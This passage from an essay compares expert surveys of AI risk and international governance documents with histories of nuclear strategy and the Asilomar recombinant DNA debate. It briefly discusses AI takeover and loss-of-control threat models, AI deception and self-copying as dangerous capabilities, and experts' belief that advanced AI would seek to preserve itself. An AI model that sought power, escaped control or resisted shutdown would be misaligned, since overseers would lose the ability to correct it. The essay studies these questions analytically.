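The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study had three monthly rounds, and 214 people completed all of them. For each danger, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was within five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

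| Danger | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

These five ranked as the most severe, assuming that companies and governments take no new precautions. "Dangerous capabilities" are skills such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, and the harm might come from criminals, a misaligned AI or an accident. This category would include a lone superintelligence, along with many other dangers. "Competitive dynamics" is a systemic failure in which companies or states race one another and release unsafe systems.

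AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes was a separate entry and did not make the top five. The experts still gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, about the same as competitive dynamics, compared with about 14% for inadequate regulation. So the wider panel took the early community's main fear seriously but ranked several other risks beside or above it.

When the experts assumed that companies and governments would take sensible, affordable precautions, their estimate for misaligned AI fell to 9% and their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%. Five dangers stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The last three are mostly slow social harms, which safeguards built into a model would do little to reduce.

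The ranking is weakened because people rated only the dangers they said they knew about. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each danger, so the table partly compares different groups of people, each perhaps most worried about its own subject. One question avoided this problem by having everyone choose their top three concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and surveillance with 22.1%. Random choices would have given every danger 12.5%, so there was no strong agreement. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth on this question but twentieth by severity.

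### Who sat on the panel

Men made up 68% of the panel, a much smaller majority than on Less Wrong. Of the 211 people who gave a region, 43% were from North America, 36% from Europe, 8% from Asia and 1% (two people) from Africa.

The panel also overlapped with the early community. Saeri and colleagues, many of whom took part as experts, include a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to manage research programmes at the Future of Humanity Institute. The organisers found participants through conferences, publications, colleagues' nominations and a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that all of these routes favour people who already think AI is dangerous.

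Neither the paper nor its supplements compare the ratings of men and women, of different regions or of different disciplines. The data are public, so others could try, but two Africans and 17 Asians are too few for a useful comparison. Gender is more promising, with 71 women and 184 men. Even a modest difference could change the order, because only 0.05 points separate the first danger from the fifth. Suppose women rated one of the five 0.25 points higher than men did. With equal numbers of men and women, its average would rise by

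0.22 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06 points,

which could take it from fifth place to first. This composition effect would be tiny on a five-point scale, so a different mix of members could easily reorder the list without making anyone much more or less afraid.

### Extinction estimates from AI authors

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed people with weaker ties to the subject of AI risk. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could find who had published at any of six leading AI research venues in 2022, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

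The median was 10% among those who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. One would expect the opposite if extinction were a peculiarly American and British worry. But people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. On a separate question about the long-run effects of AI, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% for every region. For an extremely good outcome, the median was 15% among respondents educated in Asia, compared with 10% for North America. Those educated in Asia also expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than the others did, which might explain why they gave higher odds to both extremes.

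Where someone took a first degree is also a poor guide to where they work. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about machine consciousness, included 265 AI researchers of Asian origin, but only 98 respondents of any origin lived in Asia, so at least 167 of the 265 (63%) lived elsewhere. If Grace and colleagues' sample was similar, many of its "Asian" respondents worked alongside American and European colleagues and heard the same arguments about risk.

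Belief in something like a fast takeoff is also fairly common outside the early community. Some respondents read the argument that AI doing its own research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly right, even though AI changed a great deal over that period. But the median respondent saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at everything within two years of matching them.

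A misaligned takeover requires both speed and a reason to seize control, and AI authors were more doubtful about the reason. Grace and colleagues listed 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, such as surprising people often or finding unexpected ways to reach a goal. Trying to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

### Why the surveys seem to contradict one another

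A survey from University College London appears to show that AI researchers hardly worry about extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Of these, 81% were men. They worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% gave an answer about existential risk.

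This does not conflict with the median of 5%, because the 5% is a probability and the 3% is a share of people. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone and a 95% chance that it will fill elections with false stories. She would tell Grace's team 5% and tell the UCL team that she worries most about misinformation. Grace's survey would then count her among the researchers who see a serious risk of extinction, and the UCL survey would count her among those with more ordinary concerns.

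| Survey | What people estimated or chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Probability of extinction or similar | Median 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | Whether false information deserves substantial or extreme concern | 86% said yes |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | The one thing that worries them most | 3% existential risk, 9% misinformation |
| Saeri and colleagues | Probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

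The Delphi estimate is higher partly because $100 billion in losses is a far lower threshold than extinction. But its five-year limit lowers the estimate by excluding harm from a superintelligence that arrives in 2040.

The number of answers a person may give also makes a large difference. Of the researchers the UCL team surveyed, 77% ticked misinformation when they could choose as many harms as they liked (Tech Brew, 2025), but 9% mentioned it when they had to name one worry in their own words.

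How researchers sort the replies also affects where existential risk ranks. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, lists all the categories for the 3,718 written answers, which she mostly coded herself. Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%, but "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. Because one reply could fall into several categories, the four together cover at most 10.4% of replies. That is about the same as the leading category, malicious use. But the other worries were divided just as finely. Nearly a quarter of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so worries about how people use AI would stay well ahead after any fair regrouping.

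Wording can also produce inconsistent answers. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a narrower question, about extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI. This is just one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it should be less likely than extinction from AI in general, but the median estimate was 10%, twice as high as for the general question. Mentioning a mechanism may have made the event easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other rare events.

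The people who write the survey questions also belong to communities. Grace works at AI Impacts, a Berkeley organisation that Yudkowsky's institute once hosted, and Coefficient Giving paid for her survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were asked from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". The UCL team work in a department that studies science and technology in society, and they present their results as a corrective to talk of extinction. Each team asked the kind of question its field prefers, so a community's make-up can affect what people believe about other groups' fears as well as its own.

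The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the wording. AI researchers answered Grace's extinction question with an average of 16%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an average of about 50% from the Harvard lecture audience, which answered a slightly changed version of the question. AI had improved in the two years between the surveys, but much of the gap must come from who chose to attend the lecture.

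### Experts who had never met the argument

Many AI researchers have had little contact with the early community's ideas. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, although it names a central step in Bostrom's argument. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

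People who knew the term less well were more likely to think that talk of catastrophe was exaggerated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field tested the idea by giving each expert a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the view that sceptics would be persuaded if they saw the argument.

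Experts can accept the idea of "instrumental convergence" without knowing the term. About half of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself, which is much of what the term means. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because people can exaggerate a real danger. But a newspaper that cited only one of the figures could report that experts were alarmed or calm, depending on which it chose.

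The professional groups differed more clearly. Safety researchers rated their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated at an average of 1.6, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a fellowship that Field had attended. People who think the risks are overstated also seldom take up safety research. One respondent thought the main misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI, rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

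### What Chinese, Indian and African writers name

All of these surveys were in English and drew heavily on people who publish in English. Documents from other countries give some idea of what the surveys miss.

China's main official list of AI dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The list includes biased models, leaked data, job losses, emotional dependence on chatbots, and easier access to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The committee also warned that AI might escape human control, a fear that many people associate with Californian programmers, and made preventing such an escape one of the framework's principles.

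Chinese regulators also worry about AI generating content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. None of the surveys above treated this as a danger, but it is the first category in a national standard that lists the risks companies should test generative AI for, which took effect in November 2025. A one-party government has an obvious reason to fear such content, whether or not its officials have read AI risk writers such as Bostrom.

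Chinese researchers' concerns are closer to those of Western researchers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. They grouped these risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks.

India's AI Governance Guidelines, published by the government in November 2025, list malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. Most of these headings could have come from a British or American report, but some of the content is different. For example, the systemic risks include interruptions to the supply of AI, which market concentration or international tension could cause. This is a natural worry for a country that depends on foreign chips and models. The guidelines also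 favour innovation over restraint and call for risks to be assessed using evidence of actual harm in India, an approach that would give little weight to a danger that has never happened anywhere.

African writers put more emphasis on dependence and exclusion. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), Samuel Segun and colleagues list as risks deepfakes in elections, foreign control of African data, lack of computing power, lost jobs and the environmental costs of AI. They propose an African AI safety institute and tests of AI in more than 25 African languages. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which dozens of governments endorsed in Kigali in April 2025, is mostly about gaining the skills, data and computers that the continent lacks. Its signatories see a major danger in Africa having too little AI, or none that it controls.

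There is little survey evidence to compare with these documents. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025) had 156 responses, 58% of them from Ghana. Official papers show what governments were willing to publish, which may differ from what their officials fear most.

### Whether contact explains the overlap

Chinese and Western safety researchers know one another well. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, was previously a policy affiliate of the governance programme that Dafoe started at Oxford, and he and two colleagues helped write the Delphi paper. In 2024 the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both at Tsinghua University in Beijing, joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Krueger and others in a *Science* article on extreme risks from AI. Yao and Zhang had spent much of their careers in the United States. Such contacts probably explain some of the overlap.

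Governments also share a channel through the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Its advisory panel includes members nominated by about 30 countries, including China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. India's member for the first full report was Balaraman Ravindran, who later chaired the committee that drafted India's guidelines. Grace and colleagues also thank him by name among their respondents. The safety report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks, which probably influenced the similar headings in the Indian guidelines.

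Contact cannot be the whole explanation, though. China's national plan for AI already called for "controllable" technology in 2017, before most of these exchanges began. Chinese leaders use the word partly to mean independence from foreign suppliers, but a government that tries to control so much also has its own reasons to object to uncontrollable AI. African researchers had some of the same contacts but produced a different list of dangers. Segun took part in the Delphi study, and three African governments had members on Bengio's panel, yet loss of control is much less prominent in the African agenda than in the Chinese framework.

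A country's place in the AI industry may explain this better. Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models, so Chinese officials can imagine losing control of one. Most African countries buy their AI from abroad, and are more likely to find that it works badly in local languages or that a foreign supplier has cut them off. India falls between the two, and its list includes both kinds of worry. This resembles Crawford's argument about gender and race, that people notice the dangers they are exposed to. Three cases are too few to test the explanation, and the United States doesn't fit it well, because people there were writing about loss of control decades before any American company had a machine that could plausibly escape human control.

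## Nuclear strategists and the sociologists of accidents

American nuclear strategists in the 1950s feared a weapon that already existed, unlike the first people to write about AI risk. Many of the best known worked at RAND, a research organisation that did most of its early work for the US Air Force. The strategists were almost all men, many had mathematical training, and they spent their careers studying a catastrophe that had never happened. They focused on a surprise first strike, in which a rational opponent destroys most of the other side's nuclear weapons before anyone can use them. Like the lone superintelligence scenario, this threat model involves a calculating adversary, a single decisive moment and no second chance.

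Nobody seems to have published a count of the strategists by gender or discipline, but they came from more fields than their reputation suggests. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) thanked more than 30 colleagues, including the economists Charles Hitch and Thomas Schelling, the physicists Albert Latter and Samuel Cohen, the political scientist Bernard Brodie, and the sociologists Hans Speier and Herbert Goldhamer.

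### Bombers on the ground

In the late 1950s most commentators thought that nuclear weapons had made a major war very unlikely, because both sides had them. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle. Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained in mathematical logic and come to RAND as a consultant to its mathematics department, called this belief "terribly dangerous" in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He argued that a country can deter an attack only with the weapons that would survive it, and that these might be very few even if the country started with many.

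A journalist had claimed that ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten stood at separate bases in very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million. Survival was also only one of six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to strike back, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the defences and destroy targets that might be sheltered. If a force lost 40% of its strength at each of the last five hurdles, less than 8% would be left.

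Building more bases would not solve the problem. A squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, but a single missile costing about $16 million might destroy it on the ground. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or better. Bases in Europe and Asia were even more vulnerable, because the Soviet Union could hit them with 50 to 100 times as much explosive power as it could deliver to America.

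He compared two countries with vulnerable forces to gunmen in a Western, each of whom can expect to live only by shooting first. Made-up numbers show how the reasoning works. Suppose that peace costs a country nothing and suffering a first strike costs it 100. Striking first costs it only 10, because the attack destroys nearly everything the enemy could retaliate with. If its leader thinks there is a probability *q* that the other side is about to attack, waiting has an expected cost of 100*q*, so striking is cheaper when

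100*q* > 10, or *q* > 10%.

If both sides protect their weapons, a first strike brings heavy retaliation and might lead to a loss of 90. The leader should then wait unless *q* is above 90%.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling added that fear of an attack could reinforce itself. Each side might strike only because it expected the other to strike for the same reason. Such a war would be close to a systemic failure, since neither government wanted it. Schelling had thus used game theory, which was associated with the fear of a ruthless attacker, to describe a danger that required no such attacker.

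Wohlstetter's argument depended less on game theory than on costs, distances and the accuracy of missiles. Its weakest part was its account of the Soviet leaders. He thought they might accept heavy losses if holding back looked riskier than attacking, and pointed out that their country had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War. George Kennan, a historian and former ambassador in Moscow, called American concern about surprise attack obsessive.

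### Perrow and the high-reliability school

Sociologists later developed a different account of how complex technologies fail. In March 1979 a stuck valve and misleading instruments led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied organisations, wrote a paper on the accident for the president's commission. He found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science, so he built one, which he set out in a book in 1984. Perrow, in *Normal accidents*, argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them, because of two characteristics:

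- *Interactive complexity* means that separate small failures can combine in ways nobody expected, sometimes disabling the backups too.
- *Tight coupling* means that each step quickly triggers the next, so people have little time to work out what is happening and stop it.

"Normal" here describes the kind of system and does not imply that accidents are frequent. Perrow plotted various technologies and organisations on a chart.

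| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, military early warning |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

The sociologist Charles Perrow expected the worst trouble in systems that were both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part spreads quickly to others. He also thought extra safeguards could make it worse by adding complexity. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster, for example, began during a test of a safety system.

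A rival group, mostly at Berkeley, studied organisations that handle dangerous technology with few accidents, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what these researchers credited for the good safety records: leaders who put safety first, backup systems, authority for the people closest to a problem, constant training and a habit of learning from near misses. The researchers thought a well-designed organisation could make up for careless or irrational behaviour by individuals.

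### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records on American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favoured the high-reliability school, because the armed forces had spent heavily on backups, training and discipline, and no nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident.

The records contained many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots were starting down the runway when an officer drove out to stop them.

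Backups reduced some risks of accidental war and added others. In 1961 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, lost contact with its early warning radars, and bomber crews started their engines. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* explains that the supposedly separate telephone and telegraph lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The crew of a B-52 on patrol near the radar at Thule in Greenland then told the command that there had been no attack. But in 1968 a B-52 on a similar patrol crashed near Thule with four nuclear bombs on board. Sagan argued that if it had hit the radar base and one of the bombs had exploded, commanders could easily have mistaken the accident for the start of a war.

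The false alarms of June 1980 illustrate both theories. Podvig (2023) reconstructs them minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. NORAD, the command in Colorado that collected data from satellites and radars, constantly sent messages to the other command centres to check that the lines worked. These messages gave the number of incoming missiles, normally "000". Then a chip worth less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

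At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later 200. By 2:27 the duty officer had ordered bomber crews to board their planes and start the engines. A minute later NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed in the planes. At 2:31 the screen showed 2,020 missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and officers there began a conference call. NORAD told them the data were false, but at 2:49 the officers raised the call to a higher level, which brought in more senior commanders and triggered further precautions. Two minutes later an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended at 2:58.

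Engineers then put the computers back into the same configuration to find the fault. When the error returned on 6 June, the Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their planes again.

This closely fits Perrow's theory. A feature that checked the system's health had created a new way for it to fail, and officers who expected only minutes of warning acted before they understood the problem. But the high-reliability school could reply that nobody fired because independent satellites and radars showed no attack. The armed forces had also learned from an earlier false alarm. NORAD had sent up ten fighters in November 1979, after a simulated attack appeared on the live screens, but it sent none in June 1980.

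Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the records better. He added that organisations protect themselves by blaming a cheap part or a single employee, which prevents them from learning. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) supports this point. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors refused to pay for one. Officials then told reporters that the alarm had not been urgent enough to notify senior people, although an aide had woken the president's national security adviser and told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way.

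Leveson (2020), an engineer who specialises in the safety of complex systems, is more favourable, saying none of the false alarms led to a loss, mainly because engineers had designed the systems very conservatively. The record is compatible with both views. Even if the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 2% a year, the chance of getting through forty years without one would have been 45% (0.98⁴⁰). It is also hard to say what would refute Perrow, since his supporters can count an averted disaster as a warning and his opponents can count it as a success.

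### Cohn among the defence intellectuals

In the summer of 1984 Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, was one of ten women among 48 college teachers at a workshop on nuclear strategy. She then spent a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control, attending lectures and interviewing students. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) reported that apart from secretaries, the people in this world were nearly all men, many of whom she liked.

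The language disturbed Cohn more. The analysts called dead civilians "collateral damage" and spoke of "clean bombs". They discussed "penetration aids" and "deep penetration", and a submarine officer invited visitors to "pat the missile". One professor described India's first nuclear test as the country losing her virginity. But Cohn warned against inferring people's motives from their imagery, which came from the wider culture. She was more interested in how such talk made it easier for decent people to plan for mass death.

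To show what analysts counted, Cohn quoted a scenario in which each side has single-warhead missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two missiles to destroy one. If both sides have 1,000 missiles, an attacker who fires all of its own destroys 500 and has none left. The writer she quoted concluded that the aggressor was worse off than its victim, even though a thousand nuclear explosions would have devastated the victim's country. Cohn wrote that this conclusion makes sense only if the theory is about weapons and not about people.

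A strategist could answer that the count measures the temptation to strike first, which he wants to reduce to save lives. Wohlstetter also counted people, and he argued for defending cities partly because it might mean 120 million survivors instead of 50 million if a war began by accident. Still, Cohn had found a real weakness, since analysts who plan only for what an enemy could do can come to believe that the enemy intends to do it.

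Her experience is better evidence of socialisation than of an effect of gender. When she asked questions in ordinary English, the men treated her as ignorant, so she learned their terms. She could then discuss nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn, and she became less afraid of nuclear war. Almost everyone she observed, including women and opponents of the arms race, enjoyed using the language. At the American universities that Truffa and Wong studied, by contrast, women's arrival changed what the men worked on. Ten women at a short workshop had much less chance to influence the men's work.

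Cohn studied one centre, about 25 years after Wohlstetter's paper, and had no community of female strategists to compare it with, so she could not show that women would have feared something else. White men tend to rate technological risks lower than other people do, but this "white male effect" does not explain why these men devoted themselves to studying a catastrophe. Wohlstetter's figures on missiles and bases would have led to the same conclusion even if the strategists had used more polite language.

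### Locks, recall orders and arms control

RAND's staff also worried about accidents. On 15 October 1958, three weeks before the date on Wohlstetter's paper, Fred Iklé completed a memorandum on accidental and unauthorised nuclear explosions. Wellerstein and Kelly (2018) describe it as a key document in the history of nuclear safety. It proposed locks on the weapons and more use of sensors that would prevent a warhead from exploding except under the conditions of an authorised attack. Iklé, quoted in *Nuclear Explosion*, recalled that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon.

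Wohlstetter gave accidents a section of his paper too. He recognised that keeping bombers ready for a surprise attack also made an accidental war more likely, and he defended a new rule that bombers sent up on a warning must turn back unless they received an order to continue. Under the alternative, they would continue unless recalled. Suppose 300 bombers take off on a false alarm and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the recall. The chance that at least one flies on to its target is

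1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%,

and after ten such alarms it is about 95%. The new rule made a broken radio harmless.

Schelling (1960) complained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that novelists had described accidental war more explicitly than analysts had. Most of the remedies from RAND were devices and procedures, and Perrow would have worried about the complexity they added. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian married to Albert and one of the few women in the group, came closer to studying an institutional failure. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she argued that American officials had plenty of signs of the Japanese attack but could not pick them out from the many irrelevant or misleading reports. Her work was still about a surprise attack, and her example alone cannot separate the effect of her gender from that of her training.

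Many of the physicists who had built the atomic bomb were more afraid of the arms race itself. In June 1945, before the bomb had been used on any city, a group in Chicago that included Leo Szilard warned that using it without notice would start a race that only international agreement could prevent. Former bomb scientists founded the *Bulletin* that year, and in 1957 physicists from both sides of the Cold War helped to start the Pugwash conferences on arms control. These scientists were also nearly all men with mathematical training. But Edward Teller, another physicist from the bomb project, campaigned for larger weapons and opposed a ban on testing them, so neither gender nor a degree in physics determined which danger these men feared most.

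### Discipline, employer or the Soviet threat

The Soviet threat was real, but it does not fully explain the emphasis on a first strike. Wohlstetter began briefing the Air Force on its vulnerable bases in 1953, when few Soviet bombers could reach the United States. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, many Americans feared that it was far ahead in missiles. By September 1961 US intelligence, helped by satellite photographs, had concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach America, too few to destroy the American forces. Fear of a first strike persisted after that estimate. The strategists could fairly reply that they were planning for later years, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more than a thousand such missiles.

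RAND's main customer, the Air Force, flew the bombers, so RAND's staff unsurprisingly studied how an enemy might destroy them. The Air Force also had a stake in the conclusion. In 1959 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* used Wohlstetter's argument to call for "overwhelming" strength, though he had stressed that building more weapons would not protect them. But Wohlstetter also told the Air Force things it did not want to hear, and it paid for RAND's work on accidents as well.

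RAND's government work also gave its staff secret information. Patrick Blackett, a British physicist and Nobel laureate, wrote in 1956 that a hydrogen bomb small enough for a long-range missile seemed unlikely. Such bombs were already in development, and Wohlstetter pointed out that this undermined Blackett's confidence in the balance of terror. Both men were able and had mathematical training, but they reached different conclusions partly because only Wohlstetter could read the classified reports.

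Academic discipline best explains how people described the causes of a disaster. Economists and mathematicians at RAND usually treated a government as a single decision-maker weighing the consequences of its choices. Sagan used organisation theory and saw separate commands, each with its own habits, budget and reputation. Both he and Wohlstetter were American men writing about the same nuclear forces, so gender and nationality cannot explain the contrast. However, Sagan also had decades of incident records that Wohlstetter lacked. Iklé, who had a doctorate in sociology, fits the disciplinary explanation too. Schelling fits it less well, because he was an economist who wrote about accidental war at almost the same time.

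## Molecular biologists and recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists in the early 1970s feared their own experiments, whereas nuclear strategists had mainly feared an enemy. The biologists had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, described the plan at a workshop, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

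Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work until an international meeting could discuss it. The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The fullest account is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1975.

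### Who was at Asilomar

Berg led an organising committee of five. The others were David Baltimore of MIT, Sydney Brenner of Cambridge in England, Richard Roblin of Harvard and Maxine Singer of the NIH. They invited people who were doing or planning such experiments, people the session chairs had picked, and experts on the hazards. Berg decided the final list.

In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants. Of these, 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media, though other records name only 16 journalists. The foreign scientists worked in 15 countries, mostly in Europe, with none in Africa or Latin America. Six participants worked for companies or their research institutes. Four participants were lawyers, including Singer's husband Daniel, who arranged the lawyers'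 panel.

Judging by first names, at least six of the roughly 140 participants who were not journalists were women, or about 4%. Two of the six worked for the National Academy of Sciences, the sponsor, and another was a manager at a funding agency, so perhaps three attended as researchers. Five of the 16 journalists were women.

Mertz and Singer both helped start the debate. In 1973 Singer co-chaired the meeting whose attendees first asked the Academy to study the danger. But two male scientists had urged her to put the subject on the agenda, and Pollack had raised it before them. Men and women in the field seem to have feared much the same thing.

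### Escape and containment

The organisers feared an accident in which a researcher puts a gene into a bacterium without knowing what it will do there, and the bacterium gets out, perhaps in the gut of a laboratory worker. One working group listed three ways it could then cause harm. The gene might produce a poison, it might help the bacterium cause disease or live in new places, or it might enter the cells of a plant or animal and change them. As with grey goo, one release might be enough because what escapes can copy itself.

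*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk. Each level of containment included the precautions of the level below.

| Risk | Laboratory precautions | Bacteria and gene carriers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking | Ordinary | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
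| Low | No sucking up liquids by mouth, restricted access | Ordinary until safer ones exist | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in | Weakened outside the laboratory | Copying random pieces of mammal DNA in bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste | Tested to grow only in the laboratory | Making a virulent germ resistant to more drugs |

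Scientists were to put off some experiments altogether, such as copying the genes for toxins.

Brenner championed the biological barriers in the third column. Suppose an accident releases a million bacteria. If one in a thousand can survive outside, about a thousand will. If the strain is so feeble that only one in a hundred million can, the expected number of survivors is

10⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01,

or one survivor in every hundred such accidents. These figures are invented, but the organisers did expect weakened strains to make the work safer by "many orders of magnitude". The calculation assumes that the staff use the right strain. A laboratory careless enough to have the accident might also mix up its bacteria, which is the kind of combined failure that Perrow described.

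Molecular biologists altered bacteria in their daily work, so redesigning the bacterium was a natural solution for them. They knew much less about what happens to bacteria that escape. The summary statement acknowledged that little was known about how laboratory strains survive in nature, and that molecular biologists did not usually do experiments to find out. Many of those working with viruses were biochemists. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they thought of organisms more as chemical reagents and were not used to microbiologists' safety measures.

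Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked one panel's members to raise their hands if they had experience with germs that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little. He later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad".

Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass its new genes to other gut bacteria. Scientists at a 1977 meeting concluded that the strain was not a serious hazard. So participants at a conference with more specialists in infection might have been less afraid, much as bringing an economist into the takeoff debate made catastrophe seem less likely. Anderson had a grievance, though, because a misprint in the journal *Nature* had made the 1974 letter appear to ban his own research.

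### What the organisers left out

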